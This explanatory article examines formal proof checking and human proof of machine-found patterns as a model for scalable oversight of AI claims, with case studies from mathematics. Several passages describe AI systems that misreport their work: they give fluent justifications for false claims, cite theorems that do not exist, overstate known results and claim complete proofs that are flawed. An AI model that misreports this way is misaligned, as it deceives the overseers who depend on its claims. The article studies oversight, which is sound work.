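# Human proof of machine-found patterns as a model for overseeing superhuman AI claims

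## The workflow, and why it is proposed for overseeing AI

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. Typically, an AI system makes a claim that no person could have found and few can assess, and somebody must decide whether to rely on it. Mathematicians already face this situation when a machine proposes a pattern. They can prove it themselves, read the machine's proof, or read only the statement of the theorem and leave the proof to a small checking program. Several researchers now propose this division of work as a model for overseeing AI more generally.

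*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used the term to mean the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) goes further and requires the method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that must work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. To grade the answer properly, a supervisor would have to read the records too, so the model would save no work.

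Asking a model to explain its claim is not enough to verify it, because models also write fluent explanations of false claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in long arguments with plausible filler, and that a model, unlike a human colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, remarks that nature does not try to deceive the scientists who study it. An overseer cannot assume the same of an AI system that was rewarded in training for answers people accepted.

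### Checking can be easier than finding

Some claims come with evidence that anyone can test. For example, a person who wants to know whether 8051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers could try the primes in order, and would rule out twenty-two of them before finding that 83 times 97 is 8051. Given 83 and 97 at the start, the same person would only have to multiply once. The difference in effort is trivial for a number this small. For a well-chosen number of six hundred digits, the search is beyond anything anyone has publicly carried out, but a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second.

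The person who multiplies does not need to trust the machine or know how it found the pair. The pair is a certificate, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search for it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the standard example from computer science, a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. The number of possible assignments doubles with every variable, but once an AI system finds one that makes the formula true, a person can check it by plugging it in. Some mathematical search already works this way. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs that construct mathematical objects and an ordinary deterministic program scores the results.

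Certificates this simple exist for only some claims. A single factor shows that 8051 is composite, but no single pair of numbers can show that 8053 is prime, because the evidence has to rule out every possible factor. For a claim about all whole numbers, there are infinitely many cases to rule out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises a different worry, that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in facts about the universe that people have not learned, and multiplication cannot confirm such facts.

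### From a pattern to a proof that a program can check

Mathematicians rely on proof for claims about infinitely many cases. A proof is a chain of logical steps, each following from earlier ones, that ends at the claim. No number of examples is enough. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A machine that checked only the first forty cases would find no exception to the false rule that the expression always gives a prime. A conjecture is a pattern that someone states exactly and believes but has no proof of.

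Written proofs are less complete than the definition suggests. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that they often contain gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, and lean on background that the community shares. Expert readers fill the gaps as they go. Formalization removes the gaps: somebody rewrites the statement and its proof in a language whose every logical step a program can check. When an AI system does the rewriting, the term is autoformalization. The software that reads such a language is a proof assistant, and most recent work uses one named Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, according to a presentation from Lean (2026). The fact about 8051 looks like this in Lean:

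```
theorem factors_of_8051 : ∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement, between the first colon and `:=`, is that there exist natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The second line is the proof, which supplies the two numbers and calls a routine that does the arithmetic and writes out the derivation. Lean then passes the derivation to its kernel, a small part of the program and the only part that determines whether a proof is valid. If 83 were changed to 84, Lean would reject the proof. The statement would stay this short even if the proof ran to a million lines. Because the kernel checks every piece, people can break a problem into chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence, as Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

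Without the two conditions that a and b exceed 1, Lean would accept a proof that offered 1 and 8051. That result would be worthless, since every number is 1 times itself. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the original claim. The kernel cannot test for this, so someone has to read the first line and know what it was supposed to mean.

That reader also depends on the definition behind every word in the statement. Many of the definitions used in research mathematics are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose community vets additions. In slides titled *Lean*, de Moura counts more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, in over 2.2 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard says he trusts Mathlib because human experts have checked it, but warns that some recent statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib.

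### Three versions of the workflow

In the human-proof version, a program searches data or builds examples, and mathematicians identify a pattern in the output, state it as a conjecture and prove it by the usual means. In the standard example, from 2021, mathematicians used a trained model to find a link between two ways of describing knots, then proved it. Sometimes people also do part of the finding. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how a group used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, to look for large values of one quantity. When they read the resulting code, they recognized a family of high-dimensional cubes that they had not asked for.

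In the human-reading version, the machine also writes the proof and people read it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Moradifam reports that mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the argument. Reading can also be part of the search. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT on a question in optimization theory that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu, who told Quanta Magazine "I had to play the role of the verifier," picked out the correct steps and fed them back.

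In the kernel-checking version, the machine formalizes the proof too, the kernel checks it, and people check only the statement. Early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle together produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős's open problem 728. A person then translated it into ordinary mathematical prose. The largest case so far came in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They checked it against the formal statement that Loeffler and Stoll had reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before any such proof existed.

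| Version | Who writes the proof | Who checks the proof | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proof | People | People | State the pattern exactly and find a proof of it |
| Human reading | Machine | People | Follow every step of someone else's proof |
| Kernel checking | Machine | Kernel | Read the formal statement and its definitions |

Humans do less of the work in each successive row. Finding a proof takes research talent and luck. Reading one takes patience and expertise in the field, and for a long proof only a handful of people may have both. Reading a statement requires knowing the subject and the formal language, but it often takes little time.

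People's understanding of the result shrinks too. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared values, says that proofs provide the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. Someone who proves a pattern by hand gets both, while a kernel provides only the certainty. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the 17 million lines, conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts his AI collaborator had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. De Toffoli and Duede would not call such a result a "proof", since on their account a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. That is a serious objection to treating the result as finished mathematics, but it has less force against using the workflow for oversight, because a person deciding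 whether to rely on a claim first needs to know whether it is true.

### The case for using it as oversight

Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the proposal most directly. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild can read the statement, but most people cannot audit the proof. Once the proof is in Lean, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem, and Miranda holds that checking a translation is "dramatically cheaper" than checking a proof. The essay argues from the structure of the task and offers no measurements. Miranda also concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. After the unit-distance result, he added that informal expert review would not scale as machine arguments grew beyond the experts.

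The arrangement suits language models because it does not require them to be reliable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that models are good at proposing plausible proofs, and that nobody needs to trust the proposals because the proof checker's kernel rejects the incorrect ones. The same holds for a dishonest proposer, provided the checker works. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the makers of a system called Trinity were already advertising the idea as "trustless alignment".

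In February 2026, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gave three reasons for doubting that formal verification could judge work beyond human comprehension. Formalizing a proof often took more effort than writing it, proof assistants needed extensive human guidance, and the specification, the formal statement of what the proof should establish, might be wrong. Machines now do much of the human work behind the first two problems, a change that *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* dates to the frontier models of late 2025. The third problem remains, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), an account of AI agents that built verified checking software without human code review, concludes that human attention now belongs on specifications.

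Some researchers want to apply the method to software and the control of AI systems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification, an AI system writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it, and the person runs a small proof checker. Max von Hippel, in SoTA Letters' *Proofs, Not Prayers*, presents a research agenda called "scalable formal oversight". He has a stake in the idea because he co-founded a company that works on autoformalization, but he acknowledges that the method covers only what someone can prove or disprove, and that it will not stop a model from teaching a person to make a chemical weapon. *FormalJudge* (2026) identifies translation as the barrier, since no general procedure turns plain-language requirements into formal specifications. Its system breaks each requirement into small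 factual questions and applies logic to the answers.

The workflow has hardly been used outside mathematics and software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no known documented case of a frontier AI company using any scalable oversight protocol in production, including protocols of this kind and debate, in which two models argue before a judge. The evidence for the workflow therefore comes mostly from its record in mathematics.

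### Three measures

Yield is the share of machine proposals that end as accepted results. It is hard to estimate from published successes, because researchers seldom publish their failures. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who works with these systems, told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

Labour per accepted result is the human time spent per surviving proposal, including time spent on the ones that failed. If people spend h hours examining each proposal, the yield is y, and completing a good one takes a further p hours, then the labour per accepted result is h/y + p. With two hours per proposal and one success in twenty, examination alone takes forty hours per accepted result. A kernel rejects invalid proofs without human help, so a low yield uses up computing time instead of people's time. However, proposals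 with a valid proof and a faulty statement pass the kernel, and people still spend time on those. Until recently, formalization was itself the labour-intensive step. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, from August 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimated that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks of human effort, even with every concept already available in the system.

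The last measure is the point at which people can no longer do their part of the workflow. In the human-proof version, this happens when they fail to find a proof, and the pattern stays a conjecture. In the human-reading version, it happens when the proof is too long or too strange for any reader. In Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says his proof would be far too long for any human to check if he printed it. Under kernel checking, it happens when people cannot tell whether the formal statement is the claim they meant to test.

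## Humans prove what a trained model found

The best-documented example of humans proving what a trained model found is *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney. They applied the same procedure to two problems. The work on knots led to a theorem after a false start, and the work on permutations led to a theorem and a conjecture they could not prove.

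### The procedure

Davies and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Euler's formula for solids. Suppose nobody knew the formula, but someone suspected that the number of faces of a convex solid was related to its other measurements. That person could train a model on thousands of solids to predict the number of faces from the number of vertices, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area. The model's predictions would change with the vertices and edges and hardly at all with the volume or surface area. A person could then guess that the number of faces equals the edges minus the vertices plus 2, which gives 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 for a cube, and try to prove it.

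Research problems follow the same steps. Researchers who suspect that some quantities X determine another quantity Y compute both for a large sample of objects. They train a neural network on part of the sample by supervised learning, which adjusts the network until its outputs for X come close to the known values of Y. If the network then predicts Y better than chance for the rest of the sample, X and Y are probably related. Davies and colleagues caution that a failure to beat chance does not rule out a relation, which may be too complicated for that network. They add that success is evidence only about the kind of objects in the sample.

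The next step is attribution, the name for methods that find which inputs a trained model's predictions depend on. Davies and colleagues used a simple one, which measures how much the network's error changes when one input changes slightly. If L is the error on an example and xᵢ is an input, the score of that input is

rᵢ = the average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the examples.

A high score marks an input worth a mathematician's attention, but it does not show how the inputs combine, so people still have to find a formula. Among the formulas that fit, they can choose one that looks interesting, plausible and provable. If it fails, they repeat the process, perhaps with a new sample from where they expect exceptions. Each network took no more than several hours to train on a machine with a single graphics processor.

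### Knots: a false conjecture and its repair

A knot, in mathematics, is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if someone could deform one into the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that comes out the same for every version of a knot. Some invariants come from algebra. Others come from the space around the knot, which for most knots has exactly one natural geometry, of a kind called hyperbolic. The theorem relates four invariants of a knot K:

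- The signature σ(K) is a whole number: take a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, record in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface link with one another, and subtract the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones.
- The natural slope, slope(K), comes from thickening the knot into a tube and walking along the tube at right angles to a loop that circles it: on returning to that loop, the walker has gone once along the knot minus some number of turns around it, and that number is the slope.
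- The volume, vol(K), is the hyperbolic volume of the space around the knot.
- The injectivity radius, inj(K), measures how tight that space gets outside the tube: it is the radius of the largest ball that fits, without running into itself, at the tightest spot.

When the project began, the natural slope had not been defined, and the team had a general suspicion that a knot's hyperbolic measurements would predict its algebraic invariants. They chose to predict the signature because it is easy to compute for large knots and, as a whole number, is a simple target. Their data included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, from an existing census, and about a million random drawings with 80 crossings.

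The network predicted the signature correctly for 78 percent of the knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25 percent. It was never wrong by more than 2, the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even. Attribution then singled out three numbers, all describing the surface of the tube: the length λ of one trip along the knot, and the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number that describes one trip around it. A new network given only those three numbers did as well as the original.

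The mathematicians then combined the three quantities into one, the slope, defined as the real part of λ/μ, which equals λ·Re(μ)/|μ|². A linear model given only the slope also reached 78 percent accuracy, so the slope captured what the network had extracted from the geometry. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Its signature is −8, and twice that, −16, is close to the slope.

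A patient person might have found this pattern from scatter plots, without a neural network. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the proofs, reports that the work began with scatter plots of pairs of invariants, and that the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and the real part of μ. The network and the scores did make the search quicker, by showing which few measurements were enough.

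The team's first conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂.

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but no finite list of knots could have refuted it, because large enough constants make the inequality true for all of them. Refuting it takes an infinite family of knots in which the left side outgrows the right. To look for one, the team generated 35,870 knots from heavily twisted braids of four, five and six strands. They describe these knots as built specifically to disprove the conjecture, and the knots gave them counterexamples.

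The proof paper explains why heavy twisting breaks the inequality. Giving q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows like q. The volume stays below a fixed ceiling however many twists there are. At a thousand twists, the left side of the inequality is around a thousand and the right side has hardly changed. With an even number of strands, the two quantities change by the same amount and the gap does not grow, so a less thorough search could easily have missed the failure.

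The corrected theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

Twisting creates a shorter and shorter loop in the surrounding space, so the injectivity radius shrinks and the right side can now grow along with the left. The injectivity radius had been among the next highest-scoring inputs, so attribution helped with the repair too. For most knots the radius is not very small, so the bound stays close to the one the team had hoped for. In their data c had to be at least 0.234, and they guess that 0.3 is enough for every knot.

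The proof does not use the network. It divides the space outside the tube into tetrahedra, at most a constant times vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³ of them. It then runs a surface through the tetrahedra whose edge follows the knot and turns around the tube n times, where n is the even number nearest the slope. By a theorem that Gordon and Litherland published in 1978, σ(K) equals n/2 plus the signature of a matrix computed from the surface. The signature of a matrix cannot exceed its size, and the number of tetrahedra limits the size of this one. So 2σ(K) is close to n, which is within 1 of the slope.

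A sharper version removes the injectivity radius. It adds a correction for each very short loop that links the knot an odd number of times, and the remaining error grows at most in proportion to the volume.

Plots of the same data suggested another conjecture, that when the signature is large compared with the square root of the volume, it has the same sign as the real part of μ. Davies, Juhász and colleagues refuted this too, using knots with 17q twists on two strands in one place and −8q twists on three strands in another. As q increases, the slope of these knots grows like 4q while the signature falls like −2q. They now conjecture only that the rule holds for almost all knots as the number of crossings grows, and in 2021 they had no proof of that.

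### Permutations: a theorem and an open formula

A permutation is a reordering of N objects, and the symmetric group S_N is the set of all permutations of N objects. One permutation lies below another in the Bruhat order if a series of swaps, each putting a larger number ahead of a smaller one, turns the first into the second. The Bruhat interval consists of the two permutations and every permutation between them, drawn as a network with an arrow for each swap. For example, 213 and 132 lie between 123 and 312, and also between 123 and 231, so both intervals are drawn as diamonds.

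Each such pair of permutations also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, an expression such as 1 + q. In several important cases these polynomials govern the structure of irreducible representations, the basic building blocks of linear symmetry. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* describes their definition as a complicated recurrence that makes it hard to see why they have the properties they do. In the 1980s Lusztig and Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval. If two drawings match once the permutations' names are removed, as the two diamonds do, their polynomials should match too.

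Davies and colleagues took the conjecture as their suspected relation, with the unlabelled drawing as X and the polynomial as Y. The largest drawings, in S₉, have 9! = 362,880 nodes, too many for anyone to develop a feel for by looking. After removing redundant cases, they kept 24,322 drawings from S₉. They used a network that passes information along the arrows, modelled on known algorithms for the labelled problem. It predicted the polynomial's coefficients with what they call reasonable accuracy, and did much better when they gave it only a part of each drawing that earlier theory had suggested.

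For attribution, they took the one percent of nodes with the highest scores and counted the kinds of swap among them. Swaps involving the smallest or largest of the N numbers were more common than in the drawings as a whole, and swaps of consecutive numbers were less common. This was odd because the network's input did not identify which swap each arrow represented. The mathematicians looked for the reason and found a new structure, in which every interval splits into a hypercube, made from one set of those extreme swaps, and a piece with the shape of an interval in S_(N−1).

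In *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021) proved that one particular splitting, the one along the extreme swaps, always exists and gives the polynomial by an explicit formula. This does not settle the combinatorial invariance conjecture, because finding the extreme swaps requires the labels. In an unlabelled drawing there may be several ways to split off a hypercube, and no way to tell which is the one along the extreme swaps. The team therefore conjectured that the formula gives the correct polynomial for every such splitting, which, if true, would prove combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups.

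They tested the formula on all of the roughly three million intervals up to S₇ and on more than 130,000 sampled from S₈ and S₉, and found no exception. These tests don't prove the formula, but they are better evidence than the knot data because the formula has no adjustable constants, so any one of those intervals could have refuted it.

Mathematicians made piecemeal progress on the invariance conjecture over the next four years, and the new structure was useful to them. Barkley and Gaetz (2023) proved the conjecture for one class of intervals in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals*. In another paper, they used hypercube decompositions for intervals that start at the identity, the permutation that moves nothing. In January 2026, Barkley, Gaetz and Lam proved in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*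 that the coefficient of q, the number in front of it, depends only on the shape.

Then, in October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of manuscripts written by an internal model, including a claimed proof of the whole conjecture. Caselli and Marietti (2026) had nearly finished *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, whose main motivation was the same conjecture. They added a remark that their approach is of independent interest "regardless of the eventual status of the claimed proof". In November, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) also described the result as a claim in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, and added that a stronger statement, the flip version, remains unsettled. The flip version breaks the paths through an interval into smaller families and predicts that the shape of each family determines a certain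 count. Their paper settles the case where that count is one.

As of November 2026, the conjecture has a claimed proof that specialists do not yet treat as established. If the proof is correct, it still will not by itself confirm the 2021 formula. Two intervals with the same shape could have the same polynomial even if the formula gives the wrong answer for some splitting of that shape.

### What the people did

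Most of the work in both cases was human:

| Step | What the computer did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Nothing | Suspected a link between geometry and signature; picked a conjecture that had been open for decades |
| Data | Calculated the invariants and intervals | Chose which objects to sample and removed redundant ones |
| Prediction | Fitted the network | Chose the inputs and the network design; compared accuracy with chance |
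| Attribution | Scored the inputs | Worked out what the high scores had in common |
| Conjecture | Nothing | Defined the slope and the hypercube splitting; wrote the statements |
| Counterexamples | Calculated invariants for the braids | Decided where to look and proved that the bound fails |
| Proof | Nothing | Everything |

In the knot work, the machine predicted signatures for individual knots and got more than a fifth of them wrong. People, not the machine, turned the pattern into an inequality for every hyperbolic knot, and people later found that the inequality was false. The episode is good evidence that demanding proof catches overconfident generalization from machine output, which an overseer would need to do, but it is weak evidence that demanding proof catches false claims that a machine makes and defends.

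The result was also very simple. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units each, but a single number could replace it, and a person could plot that number against the signature and see a straight line. If the network had needed forty inputs combined in a complicated way, it might have been just as accurate, but nobody would have had a statement to prove. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure needs large datasets and patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate, and that some functions may be hard for a network to learn.

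Training rewarded the network for correct signatures, not for human approval. Even so, the ordinary knots in the data made a false claim look true. A proposer that wanted people to accept the claim would only have had to show them ordinary knots. Proof protects against such selective evidence, and in this respect the 2021 work supports the case for oversight. The theorem holds whether or not the network, the scores or the data were right. It is therefore unaffected by failures in the software that calculated the injectivity radius, which occurred on between 2.8 and 7.8 percent of knots, depending on the dataset.

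Human expertise is the harder condition to reproduce. King notes that a predictive model generally works on a problem that humans have defined, with data they have selected and an external measure of success. In 2021 those humans were specialists in knots and in representation theory. They knew which quantities mattered, could use a 1978 theorem, and could tell an interesting pattern from a dull one. An overseer facing a claim on a subject nobody has mastered would lack this knowledge, and could neither find a proof nor know where to look for a counterexample.

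Since then the machine's share has grown. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October 2026 criticized AI laboratories for releasing papers "almost impenetrable to human minds", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Smaller collaborations have changed too. Caselli and Marietti used an AI system only to draw a figure and check spelling, but Esposito and colleagues disclose that two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, suggested one of their theorems with its proof and a formula in another theorem without a proof. The team proved that formula themselves and take full responsibility for the paper.

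## How many machine proposals turn out to be right

Published successes such as the knot theorem and the permutation formula don't show the success rate, because they leave out the attempts that nobody wrote up. Programs that produce hundreds of conjectures give a better idea of it, and the best-known early one is about forty years old.

### Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

In the mid-1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, a program that proposes inequalities about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs and could calculate a list of quantities for each. It proposed inequalities between two quantities, or between simple combinations of them, and dropped any that were false for a stored graph. Most of the remaining inequalities were trivial or followed from stronger ones,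 so Fajtlowicz added a filter called the Dalmatian heuristic. It kept a new inequality only if, for at least one stored graph, the new bound was tighter than every bound the program already had.

One of Graffiti's surviving conjectures is that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the graph's independence number. Distance is the number of lines on the shortest route between two points, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two. For five points in a ring, the average distance is 1.5 and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the inequality in 1988.

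Another of Graffiti's proposals was false. It was that the number of colours a graph needs, when points joined by a line must have different colours, is at most the rank of the graph's adjacency matrix. This matrix is the table of zeros and ones that records which points are joined. The mathematician van Nuffelen had made the same conjecture in 1976. In 1989 Noga Alon and Paul Seymour found a graph with 64 points that needs 32 colours but whose adjacency matrix has rank 29.

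By 1995 the program Graffiti had produced well over 700 conjectures, according to Brewster, Dinneen and Faber in *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti*. They tested about 200 of these on every graph with up to ten points and found counterexamples to more than 40, so at least a fifth of the sample was false. The others may also be false, since a counterexample may need many more than ten points.

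The Ramanujan Machine, which Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas instead of inequalities. Its targets are constants such as π and e, and its formulas are continued fractions, in which fractions sit inside fractions without end. One of its finds is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …)))).

Stopping after the next step, 8 − 5/9, gives 3.78442, which agrees with the left side to five decimal places. The program finds such formulas by computing many simple expressions in the constant and many continued fractions, each to a few digits, and looking for matches. It then recomputes every match to many more digits and drops the ones that stop agreeing.

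Checking more digits makes a chance match much less likely. Suppose a search compares a million expressions with a billion continued fractions, which makes 10¹⁵ pairs. Roughly 100,000 pairs would agree to ten digits by chance, but the expected number agreeing to fifty digits is about 10⁻³⁵. A formula that matches to fifty digits is therefore almost certainly true, even without a proof. Mathematicians have since proved many of the formulas, and Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger wrote a program that proves whole infinite families of them. Others remain open, and a refutation would be surprising. Number theorists' complaint was that some of the early formulas followed easily from classical results.

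Neither program has an obvious total against which to count its correct proposals. Fajtlowicz's running list, *Written on the Wall*, contains only the inequalities that passed the program's filter, not all those it tried. Each counterexample could also be added to the program's stored collection, and the program then stopped proposing the inequality it refuted. The Ramanujan Machine discards billions of pairs that do not match, and nobody would call each of those a failed conjecture. The success rate of such a program therefore depends on the stage at which counting starts, and the people who publish the results choose that stage.

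### Seven hundred Erdős problems

A language model can give a whole argument along with its claim, which makes counting easier in one respect, because every answer is either a correct proof or not. The most candid count so far is in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Its problems came from Thomas Bloom's website, which collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. "Open" on that site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and did not find one.

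From 2 to 9 December 2025 the team, led by Google DeepMind, ran a research agent named Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language, and 212 answers got past it. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem at hand, cut the pile to 27, and specialists then went through those. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to mark, for example because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

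- 137 answers, or 68.5 percent, were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 answers, or 31.5 percent, were technically correct.
- 13 of those 63, or 6.5 percent of the 200, answered the question that Erdős meant to ask.

The 50 answers in between correctly proved something other than the intended problem, usually because the statement on the site was faulty or the model had misinterpreted a term. Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other four seemed new, but the team's experts did not think any of them was enough for a research paper.

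The yield is 31.5 percent, 6.5 percent, 1.9 percent (13 of the 700 problems) or 0.6 percent (four of the 700), depending on what counts as success. The team initially believed that nine solutions were new, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature. The team stresses that none of the drop came from mistakes in the mathematics. Someone who reads only an announcement is likely to see the early figure of nine.

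Feng and colleagues published their failure rates prominently on the advice of Terence Tao, and they criticize the usual practice of presenting only positive cases. Their criticism applies to much of what appeared around the same time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the Erdős problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, and one of them had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

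### First Proof

Unsolved problems are hard to use as tests because a wrong answer may look right to everyone available to read it. In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians avoided this by using questions from their own research whose answers they knew but had not published. In February 2026 they posted ten questions with encrypted answers and gave anyone a week to try them. The experiment was informal, with no rules for taking part and no official grading. OpenAI used human judgment to pick some of its answers from several tries, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). That is a sensible way to get a good answer, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

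The second round was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) again used ten unpublished results, this time from contributors in ten different areas. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages that a specialist had refereed. The organizers ran all the tests themselves and gave the systems no human help. One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs from academic teams that call commercial models many times and combine the output. Before the test, the organizers tried the questions on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten, and discarded two candidate problems that were close to known results. The problems were therefore harder for AI systems than a random sample of research problems would be.

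Thirty specialists graded the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. They could call an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A gap counted as minor if the grader was confident that a mathematician in the area could repair it and that nobody would need to check the repair. Graders could not rate a correct proof below "minor revisions" for poor writing or missing citations.

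The systems gave 39 answers to the ten problems, because a technical failure left one harness without an answer to one problem. Based on the referees' verdicts, 5 answers were flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. The 17 answers in the first two groups, 44 percent of the total, passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil did best, passing on six of its nine problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each passed on five of ten, and the Princeton harness, which had technical faults during the run, passed on one of ten.

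Referees found that the wrong answers often covered the routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. One answer to the metric geometry problem cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the result to be proved, and it was not in that paper. Two answers to the probability problem relied on the same kind of comparison lemma, which the referees could not find in the cited works, and they built a counterexample to one version. In the problem on stochastic equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof but quoted a known result in a stronger form than the true one. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error. Some other answers were presented as partial, which helps an overseer, but the system's own confidence was not a reliable way to tell good answers from bad.

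The third round, with ten more problems, ended in October 2026. *First Proof* again used expert referees and gave each system one attempt. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores: ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, a Claude-based system named Siege three, and the open-weight system Humanize none. The problems differ between rounds, so ProofCouncil's rise from six of nine to nine of ten is only suggestive, but four months of better models probably contributed. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Marks ran from −1 to 1 and a declined problem scored zero, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. A person who has to rely on the answers would care more that three of Siege's five submitted answers were correct than that it solved three of the ten problems.

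### A random sample and a mass release

Humans selected every set of problems so far, but Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew theirs at random in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used a language model to remove those already settled, and sampled 200 of the remaining 1,924, with at most one per paper. Successively stronger OpenAI models then tried to prove or refute each conjecture, with up to three passes. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and a fresh instance of the same model accepted 84 percent of them, or about 105.

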